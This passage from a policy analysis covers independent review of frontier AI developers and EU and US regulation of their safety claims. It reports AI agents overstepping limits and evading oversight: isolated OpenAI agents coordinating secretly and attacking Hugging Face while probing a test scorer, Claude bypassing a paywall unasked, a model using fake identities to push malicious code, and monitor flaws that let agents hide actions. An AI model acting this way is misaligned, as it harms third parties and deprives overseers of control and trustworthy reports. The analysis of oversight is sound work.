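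Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that they protect commercial secrets and keep other developers from speeding up. That defence is reasonable for the details of training methods. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, he said he thought Anthropic had made the right call but was still assessing the pros and cons.

The best argument on the other side comes from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies because nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. She thinks researchers can develop proper standards only if they can see and debate the evidence. An accountant's private judgment is acceptable because other accountants would apply known rules to the same books, but METR had no such rules to apply at Anthropic.

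Both arguments can be right. Anthropic could reduce the conflict between them by showing the full 100 pages to a second outside team with no ties to METR and letting that team publish whether it agreed. Readers would no longer depend on one group's interpretation of ambiguous data, and other developers would learn nothing about how to go faster.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automation. Two more of the company's promises about competitors would then apply, and outside review of its risk reports could become mandatory.

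In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had greatly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. A test is saturated when models score so well that it can no longer measure improvement.

METR had also read the private version of that report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below a factor of two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

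According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out that the company thought the opposite was plausible. Readers need to know this when the true figure is so close to a threshold with consequences. An outsider with only the public report couldn't have noticed the omission. METR noticed it because it had both versions, and this is probably the clearest practical benefit of inside access in any of these reviews.

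Cotra went further after reading METR's November study. In her view, quoted by thezvi, the threshold "has already been crossed".

Part of the disagreement may come from different comparisons. METR compares Anthropic's current pace with its past pace. In its August statement, as Benzinga described it, Anthropic compares its current pace with what it would be without AI. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplies it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, which is less than a doubling by Anthropic's measure.

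For AI alone to double the pace, the total acceleration would have to be about 2.7 times (2.7 ÷ (1 + 0.2 × 1.7) ≈ 2), which is within the range that wouldn't surprise METR. The true effect of AI is also probably somewhat larger than this calculation suggests, because Anthropic's researchers were already using AI during the earlier period. Whether AI has doubled the pace therefore depends on which comparison the policy intends, as well as on the data.

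McCandlish replied that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much", and promised a report in the coming weeks on where the company stands against its policy. As Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, he decides how to interpret that policy. An outside group with inside access has said that a threshold may have been crossed, but Anthropic still decides whether it has, and the company's duties would increase if so.

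### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's monitoring

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI was supposed to have isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR thought they were mainly trying to figure out how the test's scorer worked.

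An incident can refute some safety claims more directly than any test. This one would have disproved any claim that a company's isolation measures kept agents apart. The timing also counts against OpenAI's monitoring. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its own technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack.

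Incidents are a poor way to rank developers, though, because the number a company reports depends on how many agents it runs, how closely it watches them and how willing it is to publish. Anthropic has had incidents too. Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's admission that Claude got around a paywall, without being asked, to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia. In a UK AI Security Institute test, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm from that test.

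A fair comparison would use the same definition of an incident for every developer. It would count how many incidents occurred per million hours of agents' work and how many the developer caught before an outsider did. No developer has to publish all of these figures in a common form, so an assessor would have to ask for the logs.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, started examining OpenAI's internal monitoring on 21 July, the day after OpenAI made the connection to its agents. Each sent one researcher, and the work lasted three weeks. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and another could have let OpenAI's Codex coding agents get around security restrictions. OpenAI says it has fixed every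 vulnerability that affected the safeguards it was using. METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

The reviewers had OpenAI's internal code and documentation, and their findings were good evidence of weaknesses in a safeguard. The terms for publishing those findings were poor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. Readers therefore can't tell whether the summary leaves out the worst findings. Both groups expect more transparency in future. Apollo Research later agreed clearly better terms with OpenAI, which let it explain how cuts affect its conclusions.

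### The terms announced in October

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. One of its sources pointed out that information a company regards as vital intellectual property may also be what a reviewer needs to explain a risk. Another source said that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks.

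On 14 October, METR proposed its own terms, under which developers would allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter because an employee may not admit in front of a manager that a safeguard is failing.

Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may challenge these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

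METR is the only evaluator with these terms so far. Anthropic plans three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact, and they can publicly challenge what it removes.
- The third adds access like an employee's, with similar publication rights.

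SecureBio is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August edition. Of Anthropic's outside reviews, this one is the most relevant to claims about weapons filters, but it has the weakest terms. If SecureBio publishes a favourable review, readers will have to remember that Anthropic could have stopped an unfavourable one. Anthropic has said that after this review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights. It would be worth making those changes before the next review starts.

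Reuters reports that METR also cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Without customer data, METR could have trouble checking which customers are exempt from a weapons filter and whether Anthropic vetted them properly. UA.News reports a milder restriction, that METR may have to remove these three kinds of information from its reports. Readers would need to see the contract to know which description is right.

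It is also unclear how narrow the "narrowly defined" redactions will be. METR's November study came three weeks after the announcement but used the older terms, and McCandlish describes it as separate from the new programme. If the new terms let Anthropic redact only the three categories that UA.News lists, Anthropic couldn't have used them to remove most of METR's evidence on algorithmic progress. But in its October announcement, Anthropic also named computing and training information as examples of what it can't share publicly. METR's first report under the new terms will show which description is more accurate.

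### Who could control the reviewers?

A reader can judge a reviewer's independence by asking who chose the reviewer, who paid, who decided what it could see, who could edit its report and who could end the work. These reviews differ greatly in who controlled access and editing.

| Review | Limits on access | The company's power over publication | Could reviewers disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
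| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Each company provided its own models and information | Could redact or anonymise private facts about itself, but not approve the report | Yes, where METR thought them highly relevant |
| METR's 11-week study at Anthropic | Anthropic could refuse requests | Could redact anything non-public | Yes, including whether findings depended on them |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Escorted visits, on OpenAI's devices | Broad summary only, with sensitive information redacted | No |
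| METR's six staff at Anthropic | Roughly an internal risk assessor's access, with exceptions | Narrow redactions and no veto | Yes, and it can dispute them |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One narrow subject | Must approve publication | None announced |

The companies largely chose their reviewers. Anthropic invited METR to carry out the 11-week study, and experts have told Reuters they worry about Anthropic and OpenAI making these choices. A company can benefit even from an excellent reviewer by assigning it a subject where the company expects to do well. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR set the subject for all four companies, which was a real safeguard against this, though each company could refuse to take part.

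METR does well on financial independence because it relies on donations and takes no fees from the companies, though they give it free use of their models. At Anthropic, it used that access mostly for data analysis. But its donors' views about AI risk may influence which questions it studies.

Some evaluators are commercial firms. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, on evaluations and adversarial testing. Under Anthropic's published criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they review or depend on it financially or operationally. To judge whether Faculty meets these criteria, a reader would need to know how much Accenture earns from Anthropic and from products built on Claude.

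The prospect of a job can create a conflict of interest even if the developer pays the reviewer no fee. One member of METR's team had discussed a role at Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. This was the right response, but similar conflicts will come up again in a field this small, and a rule against discussing jobs with a developer while reviewing it would be simpler.

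The power to stop a review is the hardest to see from outside. Companies could leave the Frontier Risk Report without public disclosure, and Anthropic ended the check on its computing power before the check produced a result. A company can also choose not to invite a reviewer back. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

METR has nevertheless publicly criticised Anthropic at least twice this year, over the survey in the February report and the understated acceleration in August. This is better evidence of its independence than any contract. But METR also admits it has softened some of its work to maintain good relations, so its criticism deserves more weight than the absence of criticism.

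Even an independent team can miss things if it is small. METR's study at Anthropic took 2.5 people 11 weeks, or about 28 working weeks in total, and METR and Redwood together spent about six working weeks at OpenAI. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't decide to stop inviting them. Krell replied that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He would rather have six people than nobody, but expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents.

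## Using legal powers to obtain and check the evidence

Unlike bank examiners, METR has no legal right to be on site at Anthropic or OpenAI. A few governments now have legal powers over frontier developers, and the European Union's are the strongest.

### A case under the EU's AI Act

Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of €20 billion tells the AI Office that its weapons filter covers every product it sells, and the AI Office doubts the claim.

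The European Commission would probably begin with a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can ask for the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. In this case that could include the full list of products, the filter settings for each one and the results of every test. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply on the company's behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

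If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access the AI Office can demand. This includes source code, model weights and the computers that host the model, and can extend to every level of access the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the testers are doing, which would make it harder for the company to strengthen the filter just for them. The regulation has applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

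Independent experts can carry out the evaluation for the Commission. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the experts have had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR has agreements with several developers, so the Commission would have to weigh these before appointing METR. The agreements wouldn't automatically rule it out, which matters because few groups have its experience. The developer can object to an expert if it gives reasons.

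If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk under Article 93. It can also restrict sales of the model or have it withdrawn or recalled. If the developer instead offers to switch the filter on everywhere within a month, the Commission could make that promise binding and close the matter. This would give the public a stronger assurance than a statement in a safety framework. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formally opening proceedings if there is initial evidence that the developer broke the law.

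The last step is a fine under Article 101. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this developer, the maximum would be 0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. But it can fine a company for a misleading answer alone, so it could fine this developer for its statement about coverage even if the filter worked well wherever it was switched on. The Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to respond. The company can then challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

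None of these steps requires the Commission to find out which developer is ahead, but it could send five developers the same questions and compare their answers, which no auditor of a single company can do. The public might not learn the result because the Commission has to protect business secrets.

### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. Models on the market before the duties began get extra time (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026), so an assessor has to check a model's release date before deciding which rules apply.

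The first requests for information went out later that month, on 29 August according to Mondaq or 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents model providers, so he may have seen the requests. One set of questions covered outside evaluation, security and monitoring after release. Another set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 reports that more than 30 companies sent replies about safety and security, which probably merges the two sets. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, so outsiders can't tell how many developers had to answer the safety questions.

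On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

The Commission then asked about the incidents, which included the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

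On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which cases happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. But the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If a company has no record of what its agents did, a request for information can't produce one.

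In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Sending requests is the mildest of the powers the Commission had gained four months earlier.

### Does the Act cover an escape during testing?

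The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think this puts the summer's incidents outside the Act. If they are right, the Commission can't use the Act to check a developer's claim that it keeps unreleased models under control.

Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives them some support, because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. The argument is strongest for a model already on sale when the incident happened, because its developer clearly had duties under the Act by then. It is weaker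 for a model that nobody outside the company could use. At least one model in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, and the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide the question.

### California punishes false statements

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, relies on developers to describe their own safety practices and penalizes them if the description is false. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A working group then wrote the advice that shaped SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That advice, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), calls its approach "trust but verify".

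Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have the most duties:

- They publish a safety framework and review it every year.
- They publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially modified model. A system card is enough if it contains the required information, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).
- They send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.
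- They report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, as Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains.

A catastrophic risk here means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Weapons filters clearly concern this kind of risk.

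The summaries of internal use cover models the company hasn't released, which fills the gap that may exist in Europe. But legislators removed these assessments from the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis. The law firm ZwillGen notes that developers can also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

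SB 53 is weaker on incident reporting. Several of its categories were narrowed to cases that cause harm, so a model that escapes its developer's control counts under the main category only if someone is killed or injured. No one has reported deaths or injuries from the Hugging Face attack, so it would have to qualify under a separate category for models that deceive their developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. A regulator could easily end up with no formal report of one of the most informative AI safety failures so far.

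Of the provisions in these state laws, the ban on false statements comes closest to covering an industry-leading claim. A large developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

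The claim "our biological safeguards lead the industry" is about managing a catastrophic risk, so the ban could apply. The claim would be hard to defend if the company had seen a test in which a competitor's filter did much better. A company that had never compared the two filters might sincerely believe the claim, but the exemption also requires it to be reasonable, and claiming to lead without checking any competitor is arguably not. The company could reply that the phrase is too vague to be false. No court appears to have decided the point under SB 53.

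California's SB 53 gives some protection to staff who know that a claim is false. They can go to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger, according to the explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Those who suffer retaliation can sue, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Legislators removed contractors from the protected group, which is unfortunate because an outside red-teamer may be the first to see a filter fail.

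Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so a single penalty would hurt it mainly through the publicity and any accompanying findings.

### Breaking a framework that you wrote yourself

In the best-known complaint under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for a model with "High" cyber capability, as Fortune reported. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only when such a model could also work on its own for long periods, but it admitted that the wording was ambiguous. There appears to have been no public penalty by December.

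Whoever is right, the dispute shows how the law works, because the question was whether OpenAI had kept its own promise. A clearer or more modest promise would have avoided the dispute. A state rule might have settled what such wording means, but the final version of SB 53 dropped the Attorney General's power to write rules. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to legislators.

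*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the basic design of SB 53. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules written too early could lock in bad policy, while waiting could leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this problem by producing evidence for later laws. The report accepts that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and has to make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state also has to decide how detailed frameworks must be, which matters most for disputes like OpenAI's.

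Several contributors to the report have since changed jobs, and the report discloses these moves. One now works for the office that receives California's incident reports, which is good because the office needs people who understand AI. But readers should know that two others now work for companies the law regulates, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

Two other Californian bills from 2025 covered the people who do the checking. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. This would have given developers a reason to submit to a check, but also to look for the easiest certifier. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help customers find out who had audited a company, although being listed wouldn't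 prove that an auditor was any good.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely resembles SB 53. Large developers must publish frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers, and the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the New York law contains no whistleblower protections.

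California and New York require developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess their risks and safeguards. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* stresses that this is not an audit requirement. A company could truthfully write that it uses outside assessors very little.

Illinois goes further. Its SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year, beginning in 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, if that is later. The audit rules cover most of what an auditor would ask for:

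- **Qualifications.** According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier AI safety, and follow generally accepted auditing standards.
- **Independence.** It can have no financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, and the fee can't depend on the result, notes McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill.
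- **Access.** The developer has to provide all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes.
- **Publication.** A summary and a redacted report must appear within 30 days and go to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

Law firms disagree about what the audit must cover. Skadden and Latham & Watkins say it covers compliance with the whole Act. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the text as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on frameworks, and Wilson Sonsini reads it the same way. The narrower reading is probably right because it follows the quoted wording. If so, the auditor does not have to check whether a developer reported every incident or told the truth in its launch posts.

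The auditor must report whether the developer complied. If the developer promised in its framework to put a filter on every product that can answer questions about pathogens, the auditor could find a product without one, and the public would probably hear about it within weeks. If the developer promised only "appropriate" filters, the auditor would find it much harder to judge compliance.

Among its smaller improvements, Illinois requires developers to keep unredacted information for five years, so an investigator can later see what the developer redacted. Developers must also publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which makes it easier to compare companies, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. Employees can report concerns anonymously and get monthly updates on what the company is doing about them.

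The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objects that the audits have no standard method, no accredited auditors and no agreed rules of evidence. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology consultancy, considers this a real problem rather than lobbying, and it is right. But the delay until 2028 leaves time to solve part of the problem, and Brundage and colleagues thought in January 2026 that simple audits were already feasible. A more likely failure is that auditors will be ready by 2028 but will apply standards that the developers largely wrote.

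The Illinois law does compare companies in one phrase, "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices", which Crowell & Moring quotes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. SB 53 applies the same phrase to the quality of disclosures, but only encourages developers to meet that standard.

### Washington and London rely on agreement

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, NDTV Profit reported. In early October he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The most visible result so far is OpenAI's agreement with four outside assessors. The accord gives Clayton no penalty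 to impose on a company that lets its auditor see almost nothing.

The voluntary tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have no firmer legal basis. The Commerce Secretary created the centre, and Congress has not yet written it into law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so a later secretary could presumably close it. The UK AI Security Institute is also a government body with no legal right to demand a model. Both have expertise, and because they cooperate with developers, they may get information that a regulator would struggle to get. But a developer can refuse a test, allow four days for it, or withhold the version that matters, so a regulator shouldn't assume that a model has passed government testing just because no bad result has been reported.

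The FRONTIER Act, which has supporters in both parties, would change this. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would license private "independent verification organisations" to assess the very largest developers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to committee on 23 July, with no sign of further progress in September.

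The bill separates two questions that the state laws combine. A verification organisation would judge whether a company's framework is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk if followed properly, and an auditor would check whether the company follows it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, rightly describes the judgement of adequacy as the bill's core feature. Without it, an auditor in Illinois who finds that a company faithfully follows a weak framework can report only that the company complies.

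The penalty is also heavier, at up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted 90 days could cost $90 million.

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this model, argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods faster than legislators can update a statute. That may be true, but a developer that can choose its verifier has a reason to pick a lenient one, and verifiers have a reason to be lenient, as Arthur Andersen was with Enron. The risk would depend largely on how readily the Commerce Department revoked verifiers' licences. According to Cybersecurity Dive, an earlier House draft would have had the government's own testing experts, at CAISI, certify the verifiers.

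### Should governments prescribe the safeguards?

California, New York and Illinois let each developer write the framework that the state holds it to. Suppose one developer promises that its filter will stop 99.99% of attempts to get help with biological weapons, but it stops only 99.9%. A competitor promises "reasonable filters" and stops 95%. The first developer has broken its framework and the competitor probably hasn't, even though the competitor's filter lets through 50 times the share of attempts.

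Under a prescribed minimum of 99%, the second developer would fail and the first would pass. Auditors would also have something definite to check. But legislators would have to choose the number, the test and the list of attempts, and they could easily choose badly. Companies might also train their filters on the test. Carnegie's case for flexibility is strongest here, because a bad rule is hard to remove once everyone follows it.

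To make claims easier to check, governments could prescribe how safeguards are measured and let companies choose the safeguards themselves. A state could make a shared test like the one proposed for auditors compulsory, and require every large developer to file its result each quarter. The regulator would then have comparable figures, and a company that advertised the best filter would know that the Attorney General could check the claim. No law in force requires this. The EU could come close with its existing powers by putting several models through the same evaluation.

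Flexible frameworks still do some good because they create a dated public promise with a penalty for breaking it, which is more than the companies' launch posts offer. They also let a careful developer do more than a legislature would have thought to require.

### Can the regulators keep up?

Enforcing any of these laws requires people who can understand the evidence. The AI Office can call on a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab48, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing, according to Mätzler. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could tell it what evidence to request. Even so, it learned of some incidents from newspapers. Its main advantage is that it can hire experts for a particular case and give them employee-level access to a model, so it doesn't need every skill on its own staff.

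California has an emergency-management office receive reports, which makes sense for incidents but less sense for judging whether a safety argument is sound. SB 53 doesn't give that office the power to enter a company and test a model. An Attorney General can investigate a suspected lie, but first needs a reason to suspect one. Illinois avoids much of the problem by having developers pay private auditors, but the quality of the checks then depends on how good and how independent those auditors are.

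Of the regimes covered here, only the EU can legally force a developer to let outsiders test a model, and it has not yet confirmed doing so. The table shows all the regimes as they stood in December 2026.

| Regime | What developers must file | Who can check, and how | Starts | Maximum penalty | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documents, risk assessments and reports of serious incidents | The Commission can demand information, evaluate models and order a recall | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Whether the developer manages systemic risk and answers truthfully |
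| California SB 53 | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, confidential summaries of internal risk | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the Attorney General can sue | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Whether statements are true and the company keeps its framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Framework, transparency reports and incident reports | A state office oversees developers; the Attorney General can sue | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Much the same as California |
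| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus a yearly audit report | Independent auditors see unredacted material; the Attorney General can sue | January 2027; audits January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Whether the company keeps its framework |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Framework, transparency reports and incident reports | Licensed verifiers and auditors; federal and some state attorneys general can sue | Not law | $1 million per violation per day | Whether the framework is adequate and the company follows it |
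| White House accord | Nothing by law | Auditors, on terms the company accepts | September 2026 | None | Whatever the company and its auditor agree |
| CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | Nothing by law | Government testers, with the developer's consent | Already testing | None | Whatever the developer lets them test |

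## Acting against false or unsupported safety claims

California's ban on false safety statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk. Much older laws against misleading customers and investors cover any safety claim, and eleven US states have used such laws to sue OpenAI since June 2026. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether the states' allegations are true.

A court first decides whether a statement is a factual claim or puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. If the statement is factual, the court asks whether it would matter to its audience, whether it is false or unsupported, and whether the plaintiff has a right to sue.

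### Three sentences under the FTC's rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning something likely to affect what people buy or do. Under its 1983 policy on deception, the agency presumes that claims about safety are material.

A 1984 FTC policy statement added the substantiation rule, which requires an advertiser to have evidence for an objective claim before making it. A company that publishes such a claim without a reasonable basis breaks the law even if the claim later turns out to be true. If an advertisement mentions a specific kind of proof, such as independent tests, the company must have that proof. Otherwise the FTC weighs the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence,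 and what experts would consider enough. A false claim about a weapons filter could do great harm, and testing a filter costs a frontier developer relatively little, so the FTC could reasonably demand strong evidence.

"We care about safety" is almost certainly puffery. No test could measure it, and nearly every company would say the same.

"Our filter blocks 99% of attacks" is a factual claim. A test with no failures in 300 independent attempts would barely support it for the kinds of attack tested. But a customer could reasonably take "attacks" to include people who change their approach after each refusal, so a developer that had tested only single prompts would need to disclose that.

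"Our safeguards lead the industry" is probably puffery on its own, partly because the phrase has several possible meanings, but the surrounding text can turn it into a factual claim. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself but became a factual claim when Papa John's ran it alongside advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with a competitor's. Papa John's still won because Pizza Hut hadn't shown that the claim affected what customers bought. A developer that put "industry-leading" above a chart of jailbreak rates would likewise be making a claim that it had to support.

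The FTC could then ask what the developer knew about its competitors' safeguards on the day it published the claim. Most developers would have little evidence to offer. The substantiation rule is useful here because it lets the agency act on the lack of evidence without determining which company has the best safeguards.

### Two companies that claimed too much accuracy

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general text, which is close to chance. According to the agency, Workado had suggested that the tool suited a wide range of writing, but the underlying model worked well only on academic texts. The 98% figure could therefore have been far too high for other writing, such as blog posts, even if it was fair for essays. The same problem would arise if a developer tested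 a weapons filter only in English and advertised the result without saying so.

Workado paid no fine, but it accepted an order that bars it from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. It also had to keep that evidence and write to customers about the settlement.

The other case is closer to an industry-leading claim. IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software, advertised that its system had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, had no racial or gender bias, and could not be fooled with a photograph. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for any of these claims. IntelliVision settled too, so no court tested the allegations in either case. But the FTC evidently considers a claim about rank specific enough to need evidence when it concerns something measurable, such as accuracy. Unlike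 "safety", a filter's failure rate is as measurable as accuracy.

### Who can bring a case

The right to sue depends on who was misled and who lost something. These are the main possibilities in the United States.

| Who sues | What they generally have to show | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | The claim misleads consumers, or is objective and had no reasonable basis | An order restricting future claims; fines mainly for breaking an order or a specific rule |
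| State attorney general | The claim breaks the state's consumer protection law | Court orders and civil penalties, sometimes refunds |
| Customer | The claim is deceptive and usually that it caused a loss | Damages or a refund |
| Competitor | The claim is false or misleading and cost it sales or reputation | A court order and damages |
| Investor | A material misstatement or misleading omission; for most claims outside a share offering, also intent or recklessness, reliance and loss | Damages |
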